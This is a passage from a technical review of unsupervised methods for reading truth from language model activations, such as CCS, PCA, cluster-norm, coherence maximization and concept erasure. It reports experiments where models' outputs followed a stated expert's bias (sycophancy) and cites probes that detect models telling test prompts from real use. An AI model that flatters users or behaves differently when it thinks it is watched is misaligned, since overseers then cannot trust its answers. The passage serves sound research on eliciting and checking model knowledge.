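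Suppose there are n contrast pairs and each activation has d numbers. CCS subtracts each group's average, so the projections of the n "Yes" halves onto any direction add up to zero, and so do those of the "No" halves. Assume that the activations satisfy no other linear relations, which we call general position. This is possible only if 2n − 2 is at most d. We can then choose any projections that add up to zero within each group, and some list of weights w will produce them.

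Say we want the answers Yes, Yes, No to three questions. We choose projections of 1, 1 and −2 for the "Yes" halves and −1, −1 and 2 for the "No" halves. Each group adds up to zero, so a suitable w exists. With b = 0, the two scores in each pair add up to 1. As we scale up w, every score approaches 0 or 1 and the loss approaches zero.

The same recipe works for any list of answers that includes both Yes and No. It fails for Yes, Yes, Yes because three positive numbers can't add up to zero, and for No, No, No because three negative numbers can't either. So a linear probe can fit all but two of the 2ⁿ labellings.

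Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most of their datasets, so 2n − 2 is 1,198. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 numbers, well above that threshold. With a single wording of each question, and activations in general position, a linear probe could therefore fit all but two of the roughly 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ logically consistent labellings with a loss arbitrarily close to zero.

UnifiedQA's activations have 1,024 dimensions, fewer than the 1,198 needed for the guarantee, but many labellings could still fit. A direction is perfectly consistent, giving exactly opposite projections to the two halves of every pair, if it is at right angles to each of the 600 sums h+ + h−. These sums add up to zero, so they span at most 599 dimensions, which leaves at least 425 dimensions of perfectly consistent directions.

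How many labellings can those directions produce? *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) sets out a theorem of the information theorist Thomas Cover that answers questions of this kind. For points in general position, the number of labellings that a linear rule can produce depends only on the number of points and the number of dimensions. For N points in D dimensions, with the threshold at zero, it is

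2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D − 1)]

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. With 600 points and 425 dimensions, fewer than one labelling in 10²⁴ is out of reach.

Fewer labellings are linearly separable when the points are not in general position, and real activations have a lot of structure. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends Cover's method to points that come in groups whose members must share a label. Contrast pairs fit this description once we reverse the sign of every "No" activation. The two halves of a pair also share nearly all their text, so their activations may differ very little. Some labellings would then require very large weights, and a thousand passes of training might not reach them.

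This means that some labellings are much easier to find than others, which helps the case for CCS somewhat. But they are easier to find mainly because of the spread of the activations and the details of training, not because of the law of negation. Burns and colleagues' success with very small training samples supports this reading, because almost any labelling of so few pairs could have satisfied the objective.

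Their standard procedure used more data, pooling all the wordings of a task, about nine on average, to make roughly 5,400 pairs from 600 questions. Even with a separate average subtracted for each wording, the sums h+ + h− could span up to 5,391 dimensions, more than either model has. There may then be no perfectly consistent direction, and a low training loss would be informative about the activations. It would be less informative if the wordings were similar, because nine versions of one question are not independent. If they all gave the same activations, there would be only 600 distinct pairs.

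The loss on new questions is therefore better evidence than the training loss. If the probes could have fitted almost anything, the overfitting in follow-up experiments on CCS is unsurprising. Labelled probes can have the same problem. Some of the probes in the discussion of exclusive-ors were trained on 2,400 statements, and each activation had 5,120 numbers, which is enough to fit any labels.

### Testing probes on negations

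Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe on LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. The labelled probes were small neural networks trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, almost none of them negated. If a probe tracks truth and can classify "The earth orbits the sun", it should also classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" correctly. The table gives accuracy for three layers, counted from the end of the model.

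| Accuracy (%) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, after training on other subjects without negations | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after adding the plain facts and negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Plain company statements | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated company statements, after training on other subjects without negations | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
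| Negated company statements, after adding the plain versions and negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" entirely would misclassify nearly every negated statement whose plain version it classified correctly, so its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 18%. The actual accuracies lie between 18% and chance, so the probes seem to have partly ignored the word. Adding examples of negation to the training data helped only a little, even though the data then contained the plain version of every test statement. In these experiments, the law of negation was useful for rejecting probes, because their failure to follow it showed that they weren't tracking truth in general.

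The CCS probes, by contrast, satisfied the law without finding truth. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each statement with its negation and subtracted the averages as usual. The loss fell to between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.20 from the best constant guess. Accuracy ranged from 50%, the minimum for CCS, to 57%.

In two of the three layers, the probes had clearly learned to detect the negation. They gave plain statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035 in the last layer, and 0.990 and 0.012 in the fourth from last. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, and it does stop a linear probe from scoring every plain statement high and every negated one low. But these figures come from a probe with a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can pick up differences that a weighted sum can't. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of disguising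 the negation may exist, but they report similarly poor accuracy from the other set-ups they tried.

CCS sometimes works on simple negated sentences. Schouten and Bloem got near-perfect results on statements about cities, but their linear probes averaged between 48% and 59% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, and RTE, a test of whether one text implies another. They attribute unreliable results like these to contrast pairs that fail to isolate a single feature. When the halves of a pair differ in several ways, the law of negation does not steer a probe toward the difference in truth.

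## What do unsupervised probes find when another feature stands out more?

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for a useless feature can fit the CCS objective perfectly, but their proofs don't show that training would find such a probe. To test whether it would, they planted extra features in ordinary prompts and checked which feature each trained probe had learned. They used T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla (a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters).

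The researchers trained CCS fifty times on each set of prompts, starting from different random weights. They also ran two methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA), the simple method from the 2022 experiments, finds the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters of nearby points.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

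The simplest experiment used film reviews. Both texts in a contrast pair contained the same review and a sentence stating its sentiment, which ended in "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a randomly chosen half of the pairs, and "Shed" to both texts in the rest.

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well when the prompts had no extra word. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. A substantial number of the CCS runs distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy, while others didn't, although the runs differed only in their starting weights. Burns and colleagues keep the run with the lowest loss, but there is no reason to expect that run to be one that found the sentiment.

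The extra word agrees with the sentiment only half of the time, so the task is underspecified rather than confounded. The sentiment was also still present in the activations. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, a smaller model, and a labelled probe still reached 94%.

The probes didn't always find the planted word. When Chinchilla chose between two topics for a text, the correct choice accounted for more of the variation in its activations than the planted word did. PCA and k-means did well on this task, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the planted word. The planted words also had less effect on the probes of T5-FLAN-XXL, although some CCS runs still learned them.

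### How a shared word can pass the consistency test

Both halves of a pair end in the same planted word, so a probe for the word alone would give both halves the same score and fail the consistency test. Laurito and colleagues explain that the word can still produce a consistent feature because the model may represent "positive" and "negative" a little differently depending on which word follows. Subtracting a single average from all the "positive" halves then does not fully remove this difference.

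Suppose the first number in an activation records the sentiment word. It is 3 for "positive" and −3 for "negative" when "Banana" follows, but only 1 and −1 when "Shed" follows. The second number is 0.5 if the text describes the review correctly and −0.5 if it doesn't. The table shows the "positive" half of each pair, and the "negative" half has the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| Review | Planted word | Activation | After subtraction |
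|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (3, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (3, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| Favourable | Shed | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (1, −0.5) | (−1, −0.5) |

The "positive" halves average (2, 0). After subtraction, the first number in a "positive" half is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and the other half of the pair always has the opposite value. The first number is therefore exactly as consistent as the second, and twice as large. PCA would return the direction of the first number, because its variance is four times as high. CCS would tend to find it too, because a larger number makes it easier to push the scores towards 0 and 1.

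The resulting feature is the exclusive-or of the sentiment word and the planted word, and it appears without the model computing it separately.

### Alice's opinions

Planted words like these are unlikely in real data, so Farquhar and colleagues next planted an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and then asked for the reader's own view. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS runs agreed. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions.

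The probes may have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and again at the end, and a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the two words match. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, though it does show that the probes had not found the right answer.

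Another experiment removed the matching words. The task was again to choose between two topics for a text. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose the correct topic unless it was "company", and it described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided saying the word. A new text followed, and Alice chose a different topic in each half of the contrast pair. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies, while still doing well on other texts. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic.

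These probes may have been right in one sense. Each text ends by reporting what Alice says, and if she always avoids "company", a text in which she does so reports her answer accurately even though the answer is wrong. A probe that followed Alice's answers might therefore have been tracking whether the report was accurate.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on Mistral-7B or two other models. None of their CCS probes consistently gave Alice's answers, and PCA was 100% accurate on the company texts. But the models' own outputs did follow her. When the examples showed her bias, accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. In this case, unsupervised probes recovered correct answers that the models were not giving, as Burns and colleagues had hoped.

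Laurito and colleagues think the discrepancy most likely arises because Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, represents Alice's bias more prominently. If so, the problem could get worse as models improve. But the two models differ in much besides size, so this comparison is weak evidence for a trend.

### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts without a planted feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked only whether a proposed answer was true. Another added instructions to read the question literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. On Chinchilla, both additions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

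They argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. One could reply that an instruction to avoid myths is relevant, since it may change what the model computes about the answer. Laurito and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that helps settle this. They used CommonClaim, another dataset of tricky claims, because they found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and their results on it varied too much to support a conclusion. The table gives accuracy on Mistral-7B.

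| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions seem to have made truth stand out more from everything else in the activations, rather than adding information about it. This matters only to methods that don't use labels. A researcher without labels could not have used these accuracies to choose a prompt.

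### How much does consistency contribute?

If CCS worked by exploiting the logic of negation, it should give noticeably different answers from PCA, which doesn't use that logic. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement above the level expected from independent errors is only weak evidence that the methods work the same way, because any two reasonable methods tend to fail on the same hard questions.

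Emmons (2023) points out in the blog post *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* that PCA achieved 97% of the accuracy of CCS in the 2022 experiments. A related method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, achieved 98%. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, since random guessing would reach 70% of its accuracy. Measured by improvement over random guessing, the simpler methods achieved 91% and 93% of what CCS did.

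Emmons concludes that the probes' success comes mostly from the contrast pairs, because truth is often the largest difference left between the halves after subtraction. Emmons compares this with a 2016 experiment on word vectors, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". A single direction accounted for most of the variation in those differences, and it sorted other words by gender. Emmons cautions that ten pairs are few and that the published examples may be hand-picked.

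Emmons also suggests that CCS's small remaining advantage may come from its adjustable threshold, b, and not from the consistency term. But b cancels out when CCS compares the two halves of a pair, so it could matter only through its effect on training.

PCA favors something like confidence and consistency, because both increase the variance of the differences. The confidence term also pulls CCS towards the principal components. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only that term, the learned direction had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When they used only the consistency term, the learned direction had almost no similarity to the leading components.

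Consistency clearly mattered in some of their results, too. They compared methods on Llama-2-7b using the activation at each text's final full stop.

| Accuracy (%) | PCA | CCS (median run) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 92 |
| Cities | 51 | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 |

PCA did as well as CCS on all three datasets when both used the activation over the answer itself. Over the full stop, some other difference between the halves of each pair must have varied more than truth did. CCS could exclude that difference if it was inconsistent, for example if it varied widely in one half and hardly at all in the other.

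Schouten and Bloem propose searching directly for directions along which the two halves nearly cancel, relative to how widely the activations vary. Their two versions scored between 93% and 99% on the same three datasets and don't depend on random starting weights. Neither version would help with the "Banana" and "Shed" example above, because the planted feature cancels as perfectly as truth does. Consistency can therefore filter out a prominent feature only if that feature is inconsistent.

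### Newer tests on maths and politics

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data. Most of their experiments on distracting features used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, that had not been trained as an assistant. Some methods use the model's activations, while others use only its answers to prompts. None of them are given correct labels for the task itself.

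| Method | How it assigns labels |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" |
| Random few-shot prompting | Does the same after showing the model examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Uses the model's own answers as the labels on the examples, and repeats |
| CCS | Trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the halves of each pair |
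| PCA | Projects onto the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applies the probe to the hard task |
| CCS with easy labels | Trains one probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus a labelled loss for the number statements |
| Ensemble | Adds up weighted scores from 128 or 256 random directions or principal components |

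They also included a random probe as a baseline, and a labelled probe and prompts with correctly labelled examples as upper limits.

In one task, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a school maths problem with two proposed solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first was better. They added a distracting cue that favoured a randomly chosen solution. In the sycophancy version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions. In the punctuation version, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the tense version, one solution was written in the past or future tense.

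| Cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The professor's opinion is a number, while the contrast pair ends in "True" or "False", so the probe can't be checking whether the opinion matches the last word. That kind of match, between Alice's word and the last word, is the simplest form of the explanation Farquhar and colleagues gave for their own result. A probe could still be detecting which solution contains the professor's number, without representing what the professor believes.

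Canavan and colleagues suggest that sycophancy did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three cues to the model. This is plausible, but they infer the salience of each cue mainly from the damage it does. A stronger test would measure in advance how much of the variation in the activations each cue explains.

Another task, with no planted cue, used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The statements have uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the labels for leaning better than those for correctness. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, the answers from all methods except ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better.

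An 8-billion-parameter model may encode little information about whether many of these statements are true, which would make their political leaning easier to find. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the ensembles recovered more information about correctness from the same model.

Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. These experiments are more troubling than those with "Banana" and "Shed", because nobody inserted the distracting feature and the prompt named the feature to look for.

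### Claims with no right answer

A method for reading beliefs should also detect when a model has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by mixing maths solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between.

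They measured two things. AUROC on the maths solutions shows whether a method ranks correct ones above incorrect ones. A measure they call relative confidence shows how much of the variation in all the scores comes from the maths:

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²]

where G is the set of scores on maths, P is the set of scores on political claims, and μG and μP are their averages. Suppose the maths scores are 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones, in equal numbers.

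- If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 1.
- If the political claims also score 1 or −1 in equal numbers, it is 0.5.
- If every political claim scores 2, it is one third, because the method is separating politics from maths.

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths, but every method without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%. CCS had the third kind of result, because its scores separated the two subjects. This is the same kind of failure as with "Banana" and "Shed", but the distracting feature is now the subject of the text.

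Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was just as confident about political claims. In a blog post about their paper, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that the method labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained on labelled data to output 0.5 for political claims performed well, which suggests that the activations distinguished claims that have a right answer from those that don't. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school maths with politics is unrealistic and makes it unusually easy for a method to separate the two subjects.

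### Labels that predict one another

Bootstrapped prompting is a cheaper relative of internal coherence maximization, a method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, presented partly as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues. Instead of looking for a direction, it searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. To score a set, it hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The overall score is

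U = α × (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of inconsistencies)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. An inconsistency might be labelling two different answers to one maths problem as true. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

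In their comparison, the method was much more accurate than CCS, scoring 77% against 67% on maths solutions, 91% against 63% on TruthfulQA, and 68% against 53% on judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. On maths and TruthfulQA, its accuracy was within about a percentage point of that from training on correct labels.

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability solves the problem of other prominent features that satisfy logical consistency. It does exclude arbitrary labellings, because the model can't predict one random label from the others. But "the answer Alice gave" is a very easy rule to infer from examples. If every prompt contained her opinion, labels that followed it would predict one another almost perfectly, and could well score higher than the correct labels. Wen and colleagues also show that the method depends on salience. When they invented a preference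 for poems that mention the sun, the method identified those poems no better than chance.

Their TruthfulQA result is also much weaker evidence than it appears. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to receive the same label whenever their correct labels matched. If the model correctly labelled one obviously false answer, the rule could therefore supply the right labels for the others.

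When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the task of comparing responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. The method also took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model. Their bootstrapped alternative starts with the model's zero-shot answers, puts some of them into a new prompt as examples, and uses the improved answers in the next prompt. With a consistency check on the labels, it closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples.

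Those results come from datasets with no feature more salient than the right answer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such techniques may fail where people hold consistent and salient beliefs that are wrong. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping under harder conditions but did not test internal coherence maximization itself, so how well that method does on the sycophancy and LIAR tasks remains unknown. In a small comparison, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a probe based on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. They regard mutual predictability as another way to search for a wide gap between two groups, much like the confidence term in CCS.

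### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster-norm, which changes how the averages are subtracted. It first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. This should largely cancel truth and the final answer, which differ between the two halves, and leave what the halves share. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. Within each group, the method subtracts the average "positive" activation from the "positive" activations and the average "negative" activation from the "negative" ones, then rescales the results.

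The earlier example left out any number that records the planted word. Such a number would be the same in both halves of a pair, so averaging the halves would preserve it, and the algorithm could use it to group the "Banana" pairs separately from the "Shed" pairs. For the two numbers in the example, the "positive" halves average (3, 0) in the "Banana" group and (1, 0) in the "Shed" group. Subtracting these averages sets the first number to zero everywhere and doesn't change the second, which records truth.

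The results on Mistral-7B depended on the kind of distraction.

| Accuracy on the real task (%) | CCS | CCS with Cluster-norm | PCA | PCA with Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| Tricky claims, plain prompt | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |

Cluster-norm did not help with the wording of prompts, where there was no planted feature to remove. Laurito and colleagues could not test it on Alice's implied opinion, because ordinary CCS already did well there. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems with the professor's opinion, it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. This may be because the professor gives a different number for each problem, whereas Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which makes those prompts easy to group.

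The method also makes the problem of balance worse, because a small group is more likely to contain only pairs with the same right answer. Subtracting that group's averages could then remove the truth feature along with the distracting one. Laurito and colleagues allowed groups as small as five.

An ensemble combines many directions instead of relying on one, so it might still recover truth if truth is one of the prominent features but not the most prominent. Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of weighting the directions. One adds them one at a time, reversing any direction that disagrees with the running total on most of the examples. The other gives more weight to directions that classify the labelled number statements well.

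Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that favoured correctness over political leaning on LIAR, but they failed to do the same for explicitness and toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, an ensemble weighted by the number statements ranked the maths solutions poorly. Weighting by agreement can fail when one feature is very prominent, because that feature will influence many of the directions, which will then agree on it instead of the intended feature.

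Adding easy labelled data to CCS sometimes worked better than either approach alone, but the combined probe still followed political leaning on LIAR and was overconfident about normative claims. This may be because easy labels leave much of the probe's direction undetermined. Statements comparing two numbers have no political leaning, so their activations may hardly vary along a direction that represents it. Adding that direction to the probe would then barely change how it ranks the number statements. The labelled loss would stay low, while the CCS loss on political statements could fall as the probe came to follow political leaning.

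## How many different directions separate true statements from false ones?

An ensemble of directions can recover truth only if many directions carry some information about it. In the 2023 blog post *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, Roger found that a great many do. He repeated CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten random seeds. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so his results describe questions that these models handle well.

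### Random directions

As a baseline, Roger tested untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, they averaged about 75% accuracy. As with CCS, a probe's answers were flipped if its accuracy was below 50%, but this explains only a small part of the gain over 50%, so most of it must come from the activations.

A random direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any truth direction, so it picks up only a trace of truth. But it is also nearly at right angles to everything else that varies, and its accuracy depends on how the two traces compare. Suppose the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair is a fixed vector, added when the answer is "Yes" and subtracted when it is "No", plus bell-curve noise spread over many dimensions. If the answers are balanced and the fixed vector accounts for a share r of the total variance, an original calculation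 gives the average accuracy of a random direction, counted from its better end, as

½ + arcsin(√r) / π

| Share of the variance due to the right answer | Average accuracy of a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% |

If this model is roughly right, truth accounted for about 50% of the variation between the halves on Roger's easy datasets. That would help explain why PCA did nearly as well as CCS in the 2022 experiments.

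In a comment on the post, Burns took the result as further evidence that accurate directions can be salient. He doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets, since he remembered getting close to chance accuracy in an earlier test. He also thought Roger undersold CCS, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five.

Random directions don't work for every feature. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used them as a control for probes that tell test prompts from ordinary use. The random directions had an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained probes reached at least 0.7. Random directions average about 0.5 on any feature if their signs aren't chosen to fit the data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. But these results also clustered tightly around 0.5, which shows that individual random directions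 barely separated the prompts.

Comparing a trained probe with random probes on the same model shows how unusual the trained direction is, but not how much the model contributed. To measure the model's contribution, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends training probes on copies of the model with random weights. In one of its experiments with 100 such copies, only probes on the real model's middle layers did significantly better than this baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes another baseline, the score a predictor can reach from simple features of the text without any model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, wording alone predicts truth little better than chance.

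### Twenty directions at right angles

Roger used an idea of Nora Belrose's to test whether CCS had found the only good direction. He trained a CCS probe, then a second whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on for twenty rounds. With all datasets combined, average accuracy fell only slightly over the twenty rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

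These directions all work on the same questions, unlike the nearly orthogonal ones that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found for different tasks. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a parallel result in steering, where geometrically different vectors produce the same behaviour.

On its own, though, CCS found roughly the same direction on repeated runs. Roger ran it ten times on one dataset at a time, starting from different random weights, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. The similarities were high wherever CCS was accurate, which for GPT-J meant only the film reviews. He noted that even 0.4 is quite large in spaces with this many dimensions. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03, so 0.4 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but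 it still corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees.

The two findings are compatible. Training can favour one region because the activations vary most there, while other directions sort the questions almost as well. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence about the training procedure, and can't establish that the direction is unique.

Roger calls the twenty directions truth-like, and their accuracy supports this, but their consistency on new questions is less certain. CCS probes sometimes had a worse test loss than a constant guess, and this loss rose sharply without the mild penalty on large weights used in training. Burns replied that the difference between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method. He sees CCS as a way of sorting questions into two clusters, and a researcher can always add the hard questions to the training data. That is reasonable if the clusters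 are right, but on questions nobody can answer, the researcher could judge them only by the training loss, which can be low even when the labels are wrong.

### Removing one direction instead of twenty

Roger also removed a different direction from every activation: the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average activation of false texts to that of true ones. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. This is the oddest result in the post, because if twenty orthogonal directions each carry the information, removing a single direction should not destroy it.

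In one example, each activation has 25 numbers. Each number averages 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones. The noise in each number is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A probe that uses only the first coordinate has its threshold at zero, one standard deviation from either average, and classifies 84% of statements correctly. Each of the other 24 coordinates does equally well, and all 25 are at right angles to one another.

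The mean-difference direction gives every coordinate equal weight. Averaging 25 independent noise terms cuts the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, so the threshold is now five standard deviations from either class average. A probe along this direction misclassifies about one statement in 3.5 million.

Removing the first coordinate leaves 24 others that separate true statements from false ones as well as before. Removing the mean-difference direction subtracts the average of a statement's 25 numbers from each of them. If the numbers of a true statement average 0.52 and those of a false one average −0.47, both average zero afterwards. Each coordinate then has the same average across true statements as across false ones, and the remaining variation is noise.

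| Direction removed | Best accuracy of a linear probe afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | over 99.9999% |
| One coordinate | over 99.9999% |
| Twenty coordinates | 98.7% |
| The mean-difference direction | 50% |

Each of the 25 directions points partly along the mean-difference direction, and all its accuracy comes from that part. Its cosine similarity with the mean-difference direction is only 0.2, which is why removing any one of the 25 takes away so little.

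A classifier has to sort the statements well, but it doesn't have to prevent other classifiers from sorting them, so it need not find the mean-difference direction. In an even simpler case from Roger, every true statement is at (1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, …, −1). Each coordinate alone classifies the statements perfectly, so combining coordinates doesn't improve accuracy.

### What the erasure theorem guarantees

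Researchers trying to remove gender from word vectors had already encountered this. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a word was associated with men or women, removed its direction from the vectors, and trained another on what was left. They called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and Roger's repeated CCS is much the same procedure without labels. After 35 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) later showed that removing the mean-difference direction once achieved as much as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

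In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved the general result. Suppose that both classes occur and that the activations have finite averages. Then the following two conditions are equivalent:

- The average activation is the same for both classes.
- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, whichever convex loss one uses.

A loss is convex if replacing several scores by their average never increases the average loss. Squared error is convex, and so is the logarithmic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

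If true and false statements have the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant. Replacing the score of every true statement with the average score of the true statements, and doing the same for the false ones, can't increase the loss, because the loss is convex. Because the predictor is linear, each of these average scores is its score for the corresponding average activation. The two average activations are equal, so every statement now has the same score, and the original predictor was no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a predictor with a small enough weight along the difference has a lower logarithmic loss than any constant.

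Removing one direction is therefore enough for a yes-or-no label. Belrose and colleagues also found a way to do this while changing the activations as little as possible. Their method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that carries the label, and undoes the rescaling.

The theorem applies to any labelling, even a random one. If we labelled statements by whether they contain an even number of letters, removing the difference between the two class averages would also leave no linear signal for that label. We can therefore learn little from Roger's result about how models represent truth. One commenter suspected that the result was a fact about linear algebra, and Roger agreed that it wasn't specific to neural networks.

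He added that the guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy, because the theorem concerns convex losses and accuracy isn't one. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of the points. Suppose that nine in ten true statements project to 1 and the rest to −9, while nine in ten false statements project to −1 and the rest to 9. Both classes average zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise warns that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class averages are equal.

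A label erased across a whole dataset can also remain recoverable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be unrecoverable across all professions but still recoverable among nurses. The same could happen with truth if true statements projected to 1 in geography and −1 in arithmetic, and false ones did the reverse. The overall averages would be equal, but a probe trained on either subject alone would classify that subject's statements perfectly. Nonlinear classifiers can also recover an erased label, as when a small neural network predicted gender with 85% accuracy after the 35 rounds of INLP.

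The drop to about 50% in Roger's experiment shows that outliers didn't matter much on his data, which the theorem alone could not show.

### One labelling or many?

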